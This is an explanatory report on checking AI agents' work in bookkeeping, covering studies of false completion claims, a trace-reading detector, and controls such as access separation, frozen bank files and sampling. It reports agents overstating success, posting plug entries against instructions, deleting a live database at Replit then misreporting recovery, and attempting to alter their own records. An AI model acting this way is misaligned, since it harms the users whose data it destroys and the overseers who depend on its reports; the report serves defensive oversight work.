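| One | 62 | 14% |
| Two | 43 | 10% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13% |

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The true share may be higher, because the total includes reports with unresolved claims.

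The 37% is roughly the share of reports that an editor with access to the trace would have had to correct. It is not a rate of false passes, because it includes reports of sound work that give a wrong count and leaves out reports that describe bad work accurately.

### What the false claims were about

Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of mistake in a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent conceded the point. Models often agree with a user who objects, so a concession alone is weak evidence of a mistake. They therefore compared each disputed claim with the records and excluded 56 that the records could not settle, which left 339 claims from 258 cases.

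| What was wrong | Share of the 339 claims | How it could happen with the twelve missing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reports the load as complete |
| Misreported observation | 13% | It gives the number of rows read as the number posted |
| Faulty explanation | 12% | It calls the $4,310 a timing difference |
| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 8% | It reports a reconciliation of an earlier version of the file |

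The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one fault. Almost half of the overstatements were claims of completeness, where the agent had done part of the job but reported that it had done all of it.

The 69% covers false claims that users caught, and some kinds are easier to catch than others. A developer who tries a broken feature soon notices, but few people recount the files in a folder, so miscounts are probably more common than the table shows.

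Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. In a tenth of cases, the recorded time was more than half an hour. The agent that reported fourteen task files when there were ten had also written the wrong number into the project's status file. The next session would have read that file, so correcting the number in the conversation was not enough.

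### Genuine evidence about the wrong thing

Many of the false claims came with real evidence. In one session, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the code, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request drew its code from a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded to a different branch in the main copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried to fix this by uploading under the expected branch name, but that failed because it was still uploading to the main copy.

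The tests were sound evidence about the code, but more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake because none checked where the code went. A bookkeeping agent would make a similar mistake if it reconciled a batch correctly and then posted it to a sister company's ledger.

In the earlier case of the live service reported as "deployed and healthy", the health check was also real, but it was for the old version. Its output showed the version, so a reader could have spotted the discrepancy without running anything, by comparing it with the version the agent had just submitted.

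Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state which version it covers, the conditions of the check and what remains unchecked. In one case, an agent tested a plug-in in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real service, then assured the user that it would start normally. The plug-in hung at the next attempt. Their improved wording gives the isolated test's result and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked." They have not tested whether such reports help readers make better decisions, but the wording gives readers something specific to verify.

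### A detector that reads the trace

Few managers will check every claim in a report against a trace that may run to hundreds of steps. Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do this. It receives the report and the trace up to that point, lists the checkable claims, and compares each with the records, using the four categories of mistake as a guide. For each claim, it returns a verdict and the supporting evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

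They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| Faithful claims that it flagged by mistake | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Unflagged claims that were faithful | 96.7% | 90.2% |

These rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful, about one in five. FaithDetector missed 63 of them and the plain request missed 195. When FaithDetector did not flag a claim, the odds that the claim was faithful rose by a factor of about 7.5, compared with 2.4 for the plain request. FaithDetector raised 463 flags on 409 reports, which would have given a reviewer a manageable load of about one claim per report to check.

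One claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only after the user pressed a button. It also flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file. The researchers counted this as one of its false alarms, because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. But the agent had never checked that the file was there, so an auditor might flag the claim too.

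The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and it acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors. The comparison also does not show that the categories caused the difference in results, because FaithDetector differed from the plain request in other ways, such as requiring a verdict on each claim. A company is still likely to find more problems by asking a model to check a report claim by claim, with evidence for each verdict, than by asking whether anything looks wrong.

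Yang and colleagues warn that using such a detector in training to reward faithful reports could teach agents to write false claims that the detector misses.

### What the trace leaves out

The 87% applies only to claims that the records could settle, because the researchers excluded unresolved claims from the scoring. An incomplete trace would leave more claims unresolved.

In the payments example, if the agent never opens the error log, the trace may contain only the line "10,000 records read". A detector could flag that this line doesn't support "10,000 records processed", but it would need to open the log or compare the ledger with the bank file to find that twelve payments are missing and identify them.

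A faithful report can describe a wrong ledger, even when the trace is complete. Suppose the agent writes that it posted an adjusting entry of $4,310 and that the difference is now zero. Both statements match the trace, but the company may still pay the twelve suppliers twice. FaithDetector compares the report with the trace, so it cannot replace comparing the ledger with the source record.

The trace may also be unreliable. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that some agents in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's systems tried to alter their own records, and that a small share of the detected attempts succeeded. A detector that reads an altered trace is checking the agent's report against another account by the same agent, so where a company stores the trace matters as much as how the company checks it.

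A checker can also bypass the trace and inspect the finished work. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) describe doing this in October on a platform shared by many agents. They checked ten announcements that a particular fix was in a particular program file, and four failed. In two of the four, the fix was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder outside the search. The fourth verdict could not be reproduced because nobody had written down the rule behind it. The researchers also ran the platform, including the account that announced the fixes. Ten claims from an account run by the researchers can't establish a failure rate, but the fourth verdict shows that a checker's "fail" needs evidence too.

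### What Anthropic has found in its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports how the company tested the models and what it found. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of part of that card, covers 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company and describes six recurring kinds of failure. For example, Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

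Digital Applied (2026) cites a more encouraging result from the same card, a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65% suggests that the test was designed to elicit dishonesty, so neither figure is a good estimate for routine work. The large difference between the models is more informative.

In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that, in automated tests of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

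The September card also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that told it to assert something it knew to be false. A finance department writes these instructions for its agent. If they called for it, the model might falsely report a $4,310 discrepancy as a "timing difference" because it considered the lie harmless, even if it would refuse to hide a missing million.

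Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models well, so its unflattering findings are more credible than its flattering ones. Even so, the improvement on completed tasks is plausible, and the rate for current models may well be lower than 37%. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used came from developers who opted in between January and April 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos 5, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses. Models also change quickly, so a company that measures its agent's reports will need to repeat the measurement after each upgrade. For example, Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

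### How far coding resembles data work

Some of the coding sessions were close to data work. In one session from Yang and colleagues' study, an agent tried to repair the set-up of a database with missing tables, and reported that the tables would now exist. Its code split the set-up commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so none of the commands ran. A data-loading program that skips rows without reporting it fails in the same way.

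In another case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page still requested only 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. A manager reviewing an exception list cut off at 100 items would likewise wrongly believe she had seen everything.

False reports tend to come to light sooner in software than in bookkeeping, though. The developer with the missing tables restarted the server and saw the same error messages. Nothing crashes when twelve payments are missing from a ledger, and the first sign may be a supplier returning a duplicate payment weeks later. Finance staff would probably notice fewer false reports than developers do, so a low number of complaints from them is weaker evidence that the reports are accurate.

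Data work is easier to check than software development, where whether a feature works depends on what the developer wanted. A program can verify most of the claims in a reconciliation report exactly, for example by checking whether a payment appears in both the ledger and the bank's own list.

The users also differ from those in finance. SWE-chat's users are early adopters working on public projects, and Yang and colleagues say their results may not transfer to companies with stricter access rules and release procedures. It seems reasonable to expect the same kinds of false claim in finance, but not at the same rates.

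### The deleted database at Replit

The best-known false report about data came from a programming tool. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. He said Replit was separating the databases agents use during development from live ones.

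Lemkin also reported that the agent had covered up earlier faults with invented data. When he asked it to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had panicked. Many news stories repeated this as the reason, but it was another of the agent's statements about its own work, and nobody outside could check it. The two men's accounts are good evidence of what happened to the database but much weaker evidence of why the agent deleted it.

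The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that the deleted data could not be restored. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. Reports of failure therefore need checking too. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding by hand a database that Replit could still recover.

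## Which controls hold, applied to one agent workflow

In the payments example, the bank file lists 10,000 payments totaling $1,250,000. The ledger holds 9,988 of them plus the $4,310 "timing difference", and the agent has reported that all checks passed. Whether a control exposes the error depends mostly on which of its inputs come from the agent.

### Six controls on one ledger

Comparing the two totals finds nothing, because the agent calculated the extra entry to make them agree.

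A record count does better because it shows that the ledger has 9,988 entries with a bank payment reference, twelve fewer than the bank file. But the count and the total would both agree if the agent split the $4,310 into twelve invented payments.

Recomputing the result from the agent's cleaned file can miss an error completely. If the agent had dropped the twelve rows while cleaning the file, it would not have needed a plug. The cleaned file and the ledger would both contain 9,988 payments totaling $1,245,690, so even a perfect matching program would find no difference.

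When the same program reads the original bank file, it lists the twelve payments that have no ledger entry, along with any plug. It has to compare the supplier as well as the reference and the amount. Otherwise the agent could post all twelve payments to a miscellaneous account and they would match, while the suppliers' balances still showed the money as owed.

*Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends matching on exact identifiers because the results are easier to audit than similarity scores, but warns that this works less well when identifiers are inconsistent. Here the program would need a list that links old supplier numbers to new ones, and someone other than the agent would have to maintain it.

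Matching can't find payments that are missing from the source file. Suppose the bank made 10,050 payments and the download stopped after 10,000. The program would still find the twelve, but not the fifty missing from the download.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a similar problem in records that nobody had altered. A company that monitors public web addresses found 82 that it might have read only in part. For 74 of them, the data stopped at exactly the maximum size its software would read. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but not that the file is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose labelling each record with what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the reading finished. Checking the bank file against a payment count and closing balance obtained separately from the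 bank would reveal the fifty missing payments.

None of these controls detects a payment recorded in the wrong account. If the agent records an $1,800 printer as office supplies when company policy treats it as equipment, the reference, amount and supplier still match, and the entry still balances. Somebody has to compare the entry with the invoice and the policy.

| Control | What must not come from the agent | What it catches | What defeats it |
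|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing totals | Either total | Errors that change the sum | A plug entry, or errors that offset each other |
| Record count | Either count | Missing or duplicate records | One invented record for each missing one |
| Matching the cleaned file to the ledger | The cleaned file, which makes this check unsafe | Errors made after cleaning | Rows lost or changed during cleaning |
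| Matching the source record to the ledger | The source file, the matching program, the list of supplier numbers | Missing, duplicate, altered and invented payments | An incomplete source file, or a mistake in the program |
| External confirmation | The bank's address or login, the list of accounts, the reply | Payments missing from the source file | Errors the bank can't see, such as a wrong ledger account |
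| Review against documents | The choice of documents | Wrong accounts, wrong periods, unsupported payments | Forged or missing documents, or a careless reviewer |

Once a program matches every payment to the source record, checking totals and counts reveals little more about the ledger. It is still a quick way to confirm that the program read the whole file.

### Dividing the access rights

To keep the agent away from the inputs in the second column, a company has to restrict what it can change. Telling it not to touch them is not enough, since some of the models in AccountingBench made plug entries against instructions. One workable division is:

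| | Bank file | Proposed entries | Ledger | Check programs | Results and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download program | Writes once | No access | No access | No access | Adds a download record |
| Agent | Reads a copy | Writes | Reads | No access | Reads the exceptions |
| Posting program | No access | Reads | Writes | No access | Adds a posting record |
| Check runner | Reads | Reads | Reads | Runs | Writes |
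| Code owner outside finance | No access | No access | No access | Edits | Reads |
| Finance manager | Reads | Reads | Reads | Reads | Reads, then releases |

Adding a second agent as approver doesn't necessarily separate the duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when agents can approve one another's requests, a formal separation can become self-approval. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents use, forbids authors to approve their own versions. It enforces the rule in the software that changes a document's status, so an agent can't avoid it by bypassing the approval screen. A company could apply the same rule to ledger entries and count all agents in one workflow as a single author.

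The company should also review permissions across all its systems together. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), of the accounting firm PwC, illustrate why with four agents that handle sales, accounting, purchasing and payroll. Each agent has suitable permissions in its own system, but in 87 cases the chain pays more commission than the company earns on the deal. Although this is an illustration and not a test, a similar problem could arise if one agent can change supplier details and another can release payments.

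### Freezing the source record

The workflow starts with the download program, which has its own read-only bank login. It saves the bank file where nobody can overwrite it, and records the time, the number of rows and whether the download finished. It also stores a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if they change.

According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, US rules let brokers protect electronic records with either write-once storage or a log that makes it possible to recreate any record that has changed. The accountancy body ICAEW, in *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), also advises keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach.

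### Letting the agent propose entries

The agent cleans its copy of the bank file and writes proposed entries to a separate area. The posting program rejects any that lack a bank payment reference and loads the rest into the ledger. This check blocks the $4,310 plug, although the agent could still attach a genuine reference to a wrong entry.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) takes this division further. Its agent has no standing authority to carry out a transaction. The agent submits a proposal to a separate program, which checks the proposal against the company's limits and approvals and issues a single-use permit for exactly that transaction.

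The test ran 36 prepared attacks against a prototype, such as changing the recipient after approval. With direct access to the payment system, all 36 succeeded. Checks inside the agent's own software stopped 16, and the permit system stopped all 36. All three set-ups accepted the eight valid transactions. The test used no live language model, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences. It therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a finance department would benefit from it.

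Tying approval to exact contents is the useful part for a ledger. If an agent changes a date format after the noon reconciliation, the noon approval no longer applies.

### Running checks that the agent cannot skip

After every load, the check runner matches the ledger to the frozen bank file, because the loading program can skip rows that were correct in the proposed entries. The runner starts automatically, since agents in the Brazilian audit test often did worse when the rules engine was optional.

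Some agent software does not independently check that the work is finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an open-source harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness's documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration" and states that no independent evaluator confirms it. A company using such a harness has to add its own checks. By contrast, *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes software that stores the agent's claim that it has finished but never uses the claim to decide whether to stop.

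*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) tested a rule that lets an agent report success only after a check has run and passed. On 50 tasks that required fixing real software bugs, the rate of false success reports was 0.67% with the rule, compared with 33.7% for another system. Across all 70 tasks in the study, the rate with the rule was 0.95%, or 10 of 1,050 runs.

Deng attributes the remaining false reports to checks that did not cover the whole goal. In an earlier trial, a weak model had to write a program that rejected several kinds of dangerous file path. It reduced that requirement to one simple check, which a one-line fix satisfied. In Deng's system, the model writes its own checks before it starts work. A bookkeeping agent that wrote "the difference is zero" as its check could post a plug entry, run the check and pass. The company should therefore write the checks itself.

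Fixed rules are the better choice for errors that the company can define exactly. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test with 24 faulty evidence files about computer networks. The files had four kinds of fault, including outdated data and summaries presented as raw output. Two small language models accepted all 24 files, and a fixed program rejected them all. However, the researchers had written the program for those four kinds of fault, and their system's existing rules had let every file through.

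The runner also needs three possible results: passed, failed and could not run. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had one agent write tests for another agent's programs. Their test software ran some of these tests incorrectly and counted them as failures, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they initially classed as invalid. Reporting an unreadable bank file as a failure wastes time, though it is better than reporting it as a pass.

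### Keeping a record that someone can replay

The runner sends its results straight to the manager and stores them where the agent can't write. The harness does the same with the trace. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* treats any record the agent can rewrite as part of the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

Even an unaltered agent log can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a message and doesn't log it. An independent gateway, a program that all the agent's messages pass through, would still record the message. The ledger database can do the same for postings by keeping its own list, which the runner compares with the trace.

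The company can easily rerun the check if it keeps the bank file, the version of the matching program it used, and a copy of the ledger as it stood at the time.

Replaying the agent is much less reliable. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents repeatedly on invented data problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, it chose to quarantine the record all three times but only once called the tool that alerts a person.

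Khatchadourian's logs also have two faults that a company should avoid. When the software couldn't find a decision in the agent's answer, it recorded "quarantine" by default, so nobody could tell later whether the agent had chosen it. For some cases it saved empty lists instead of the tools' outputs, which made it impossible to check the evidence behind the answers. A useful record includes the model version, the instructions, each command with its full input and output, and any errors or retries.

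Companies also have to decide how long to keep this material. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that neither the Act nor the US broker rules settle whether an agent's prompts and reasoning count as records.

### Holding the release until someone explains the differences

The company doesn't close the month until every difference has an explanation and evidence. This is a better condition than requiring a difference of zero, because the agent could reach zero by entering a plug, and a reconciliation done honestly may still show a difference.

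A program can test some explanations. For example, the runner should reject "timing difference" for any payment in the bank file that has no ledger entry, because the bank has already made that payment.

Unresolved differences need an owner and a deadline. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* recommends tracking their age so that nobody has to search for old ones. Gong and colleagues also record when to escalate a difference and who may write it off. Just before release, a program compares the ledger's current fingerprint with the one in the check results. If the ledger has changed, the checks run again.

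An agent sometimes needs somewhere to put a payment it can't classify. Accountants use a suspense account for this, which holds entries until someone establishes where they belong. Without limits, the account also makes it easy to post a plug.

The posting program should accept a suspense entry only if it corresponds to one bank payment. It would then reject the single $4,310 entry but accept the twelve payments entered separately, each with its supplier's name. The company must also keep the invoices for those payments out of the next payment run until somebody moves the payments to the suppliers' accounts.

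The account should have a limit on the total of its entries, ignoring their signs, because a limit on the balance would miss entries of $50,000 and −$50,000 that cancel out. It should also have a limit on the age of each entry, and someone other than the agent should clear the entries. The reviewer should also look at entries posted and cleared since the last review, because an account can be emptied before it is checked, as Leeson did with account 88888 for the auditors' reporting date. An agent may use "rounding differences" or "miscellaneous expenses" accounts in the same way, so the same limits should cover them.

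### How many passes to redo

The runner's checks can be wrong and don't cover every judgement, so the company should still take a random sample of the work that passed and redo it from the source records.

If 5% of passes are false, the chance that all 59 in a random sample are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the company redoes 59 and finds no false passes, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 falls just short, at 5.1%. Lower rates require much larger samples:

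| False-pass rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Passes to redo, if none turns out to be false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One false pass among the 59 raises the upper limit from about 5% to 7.8%. The company can decide in advance to sample 93 passes instead, which allows one false pass with a 5% limit. It can't keep adding passes until the result looks acceptable and still claim 95% confidence.

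The calculation assumes that the agent can't choose or predict the sample. A separate program should draw the sample after the agent has submitted its reports. If the company always redoes the first 59 jobs of the month, the result doesn't apply to the rest, which may be harder or run after a model update.

It also assumes that the person redoing the work notices every false pass. If she notices only 80% of them, a clean sample of 59 rules out a rate of 6.25%, not 5%.

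Random samples can miss rare types of job, as the Allfirst audit showed. If 1% of the jobs involve foreign currency, a sample of 59 has a 55% chance of containing none. The company should sample such jobs separately or redo them all. It should also start a new sample whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the bank file's format.

### Using the agent's report as an index

With these checks in place, nobody has to rely on the agent's statement that "all checks passed". The agent's report can still save a reviewer time by showing where to find the evidence for each claim.

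In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) requires the agent to give, for each claim, the value, the recorded outputs that support it and the calculation that links them. A fixed program repeats the calculation, and the agent can't finish until the program has confirmed every required claim. An agent that reported 10,000 posted payments would have to cite a query of the ledger, and the program would count 9,988 and reject the claim.

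Liu tested the program on 288 faulty endings, with faults such as a missing part of the answer or a changed figure, and it accepted none. An existing checking program accepted 252. A language model that read the whole trace accepted 56 and also held back 18 of 36 sound answers. The faults closely matched what Liu's program looks for, which gave it an advantage.

In live runs that started from incomplete work, agents under this rule never finished early in 66 attempts, while agents under the existing system did so 40 times. Across all live runs, agents under the rule properly completed 97 of 132 tasks, compared with 92 under the existing system.

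A plug could still get through, because the trace would support a claim that the difference is zero. The agent doesn't write the list of required claims that Liu's program relies on, so the company would have to add "every bank payment has a ledger entry for the same supplier and amount" to that list.

The manager can also use the report to measure the agent. Each month, the runner can count how many of the agent's claims contradict the runner's results. Any problem the agent admits is worth investigating immediately, because the agent may have noticed something that no rule covers. If the report mentions no problems, the reviewer should still do the usual checks.

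### What the 2026 designs have tested

The tests of these designs cover separate parts of the workflow, mostly outside bookkeeping, and some designs have no tests. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), for example, describes a system that accepts finished work only after explicit checks, but does not claim that this system outperforms one without the checks.

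| Design | Tested so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deng: no success report without a passed check | 1,050 runs on programming tasks | Whether the checks would cover a bookkeeping goal |
| Liu: a program recomputes each claim | Faulty endings and live runs on invented data | Errors that the program has no rule for |
| Sion and April: a separate agent tests the work | 46 planted faults in three small programs | Whether it stops faulty work, since the first agent's finished programs were all correct |
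| Gong and colleagues: single-use permits | 36 attacks and eight valid transactions, without a live model | Results in a working finance department |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander: grades for independence | Calculations from assumed rates | How many errors each grade would catch |
| *AI Agent Observability in Finance*: an auditing agent that reads protected records | Nothing | Whether it finds errors that fixed checks miss |

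Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades help find weak points in an audit. They score it on who controls the checker, what components the checker shares with the agent, and who could alter the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of these scores. An internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family gets zero, the same as an agent that checks its own work.

Using the lowest score makes sense against an opponent who looks for the weakest point, but it is too harsh for an agent that makes honest mistakes, because a second agent from the same family will still catch some of them. The paper's assumed rates give an estimate that an audit by that second agent would find only 5.9% of the detectable faults the first agent missed. Because the estimate depends on those assumptions, it shouldn't guide a company's budget.

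Keeping source records out of the agent's reach and making checks compulsory are the best-supported controls, with evidence from the fraud cases, the audit experiments and the agent tests. There is much less evidence for permits and auditing agents. None of these studies ran the whole workflow on a real ledger. Before using the workflow, a company can fill part of that gap by running the test with twelve unloadable payments on copies of its old bank files. Tumpati and colleagues have also released the program that generates FinBalance's records, so a company can create new test documents.

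### The cost of doing the work twice

Most of the repetition in this workflow takes little time or money, because a program can match 10,000 payments in seconds. Liu's checks added about a quarter of a cent and 2.3 seconds per task. It takes more time and money to write the matching program and update it when the bank changes its file.

Adding a second agent to check the work uses more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). In Sion and April's study, the checking agent used about 67,000 tokens per program when it worked only from the specification, and 126,000 when it went on to read the code. It found 91% and 95% of the planted faults, respectively, compared with 85% for the first agent's own tests.

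The checking agent also blocked correct work. Even after Sion and April fixed the problem in their test software, the fuller check would have stopped correct programs in eight of 15 cases, and someone has to investigate each false alarm. A fixed program is cheaper and more thorough for matching payments, so it makes sense to save the second agent for contracts and invoices.

Staff time is the most expensive part. If redoing one pass takes 15 minutes, a sample of 59 takes almost 15 hours. A company that can't spare those hours every month could redo about 20 a month and draw its conclusion each quarter, provided the agent and its instructions stay the same.

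### Entries with no single right answer

Matching programs need a correct answer to compare with, but some entries, such as an estimate of how much of an overdue invoice the customer will pay, don't have one.

Gong and colleagues distinguish rules that software can enforce, facts that software can only record on someone's word, and judgements that people have to make. A program can require two people to approve any large write-off. It can record a warehouse worker's statement that goods arrived, but can't confirm it. People have to judge whether the customer will pay.

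The company can still check much of the work around a judgement. Suppose a customer owes $20,000 and company policy allows a provision (the amount set aside for the expected loss) of 30% to 60% for a debt that old. A program can confirm the debt and its age and reject any provision outside $6,000 to $12,000. The manager then chooses her own figure before she sees the agent's. If the two differ, the file should contain both figures and her reasons, and the status should read "judgement" rather than "passed".

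The policy is often unclear. In Sion and April's study, an agent that read the specification before seeing the program raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. A finance team could ask a second agent to list the gaps in its accounting policy before month-end, while there is still time to fill them.

### Reviewers who approve without looking

In this workflow, a careless manager can't release a reconciliation with unmatched payments just by clicking "approve", because the release program reads the runner's results. But she can still accept a poor explanation or a wrong account.

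*AI Agent Observability in Finance* recommends that reviewers check the underlying records instead of an agent's summary. The approval screen could show the invoice first and ask the reviewer which account it belongs in. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it is practical only for a short list of entries, chosen partly by risk and partly at random.

The company can also test how well the reviewers catch errors. Each quarter, someone outside the team could add 20 entries with known errors to the review queue and remove them before posting. If the reviewers catch only six, their approval is weak evidence that the other entries are correct. The company might then shorten the queue or give the reviewers more time.

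Some managers will look carefully and approve anyway because of a deadline. If the system allows overrides, it should record who used one and why, and send those records to someone who isn't under the same deadline.

### Teams of one or two

A small firm doesn't have a separate person for each row of the access table, but several rows are programs and don't need one. The owner can hold the bank login and release the month's accounts, while an outside accountant keeps the only password that can change the matching program and the agent only proposes entries. This arrangement is a compensating control, and it takes a few hours of the accountant's time.

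ICAEW recommends naming one person responsible for each agent's access and actions. It also recommends a stop switch that operates outside the agent's reasoning and removes its access, so the agent can't override it. An owner can do both without extra staff.

Sampling is little use to a firm that does one reconciliation a month. Twelve clean results in a year show, with 95% confidence, only that the false-pass rate is below 22%. The firm should use a program to match every payment every month, and the owner can use the time saved to compare unusual payments with their invoices.
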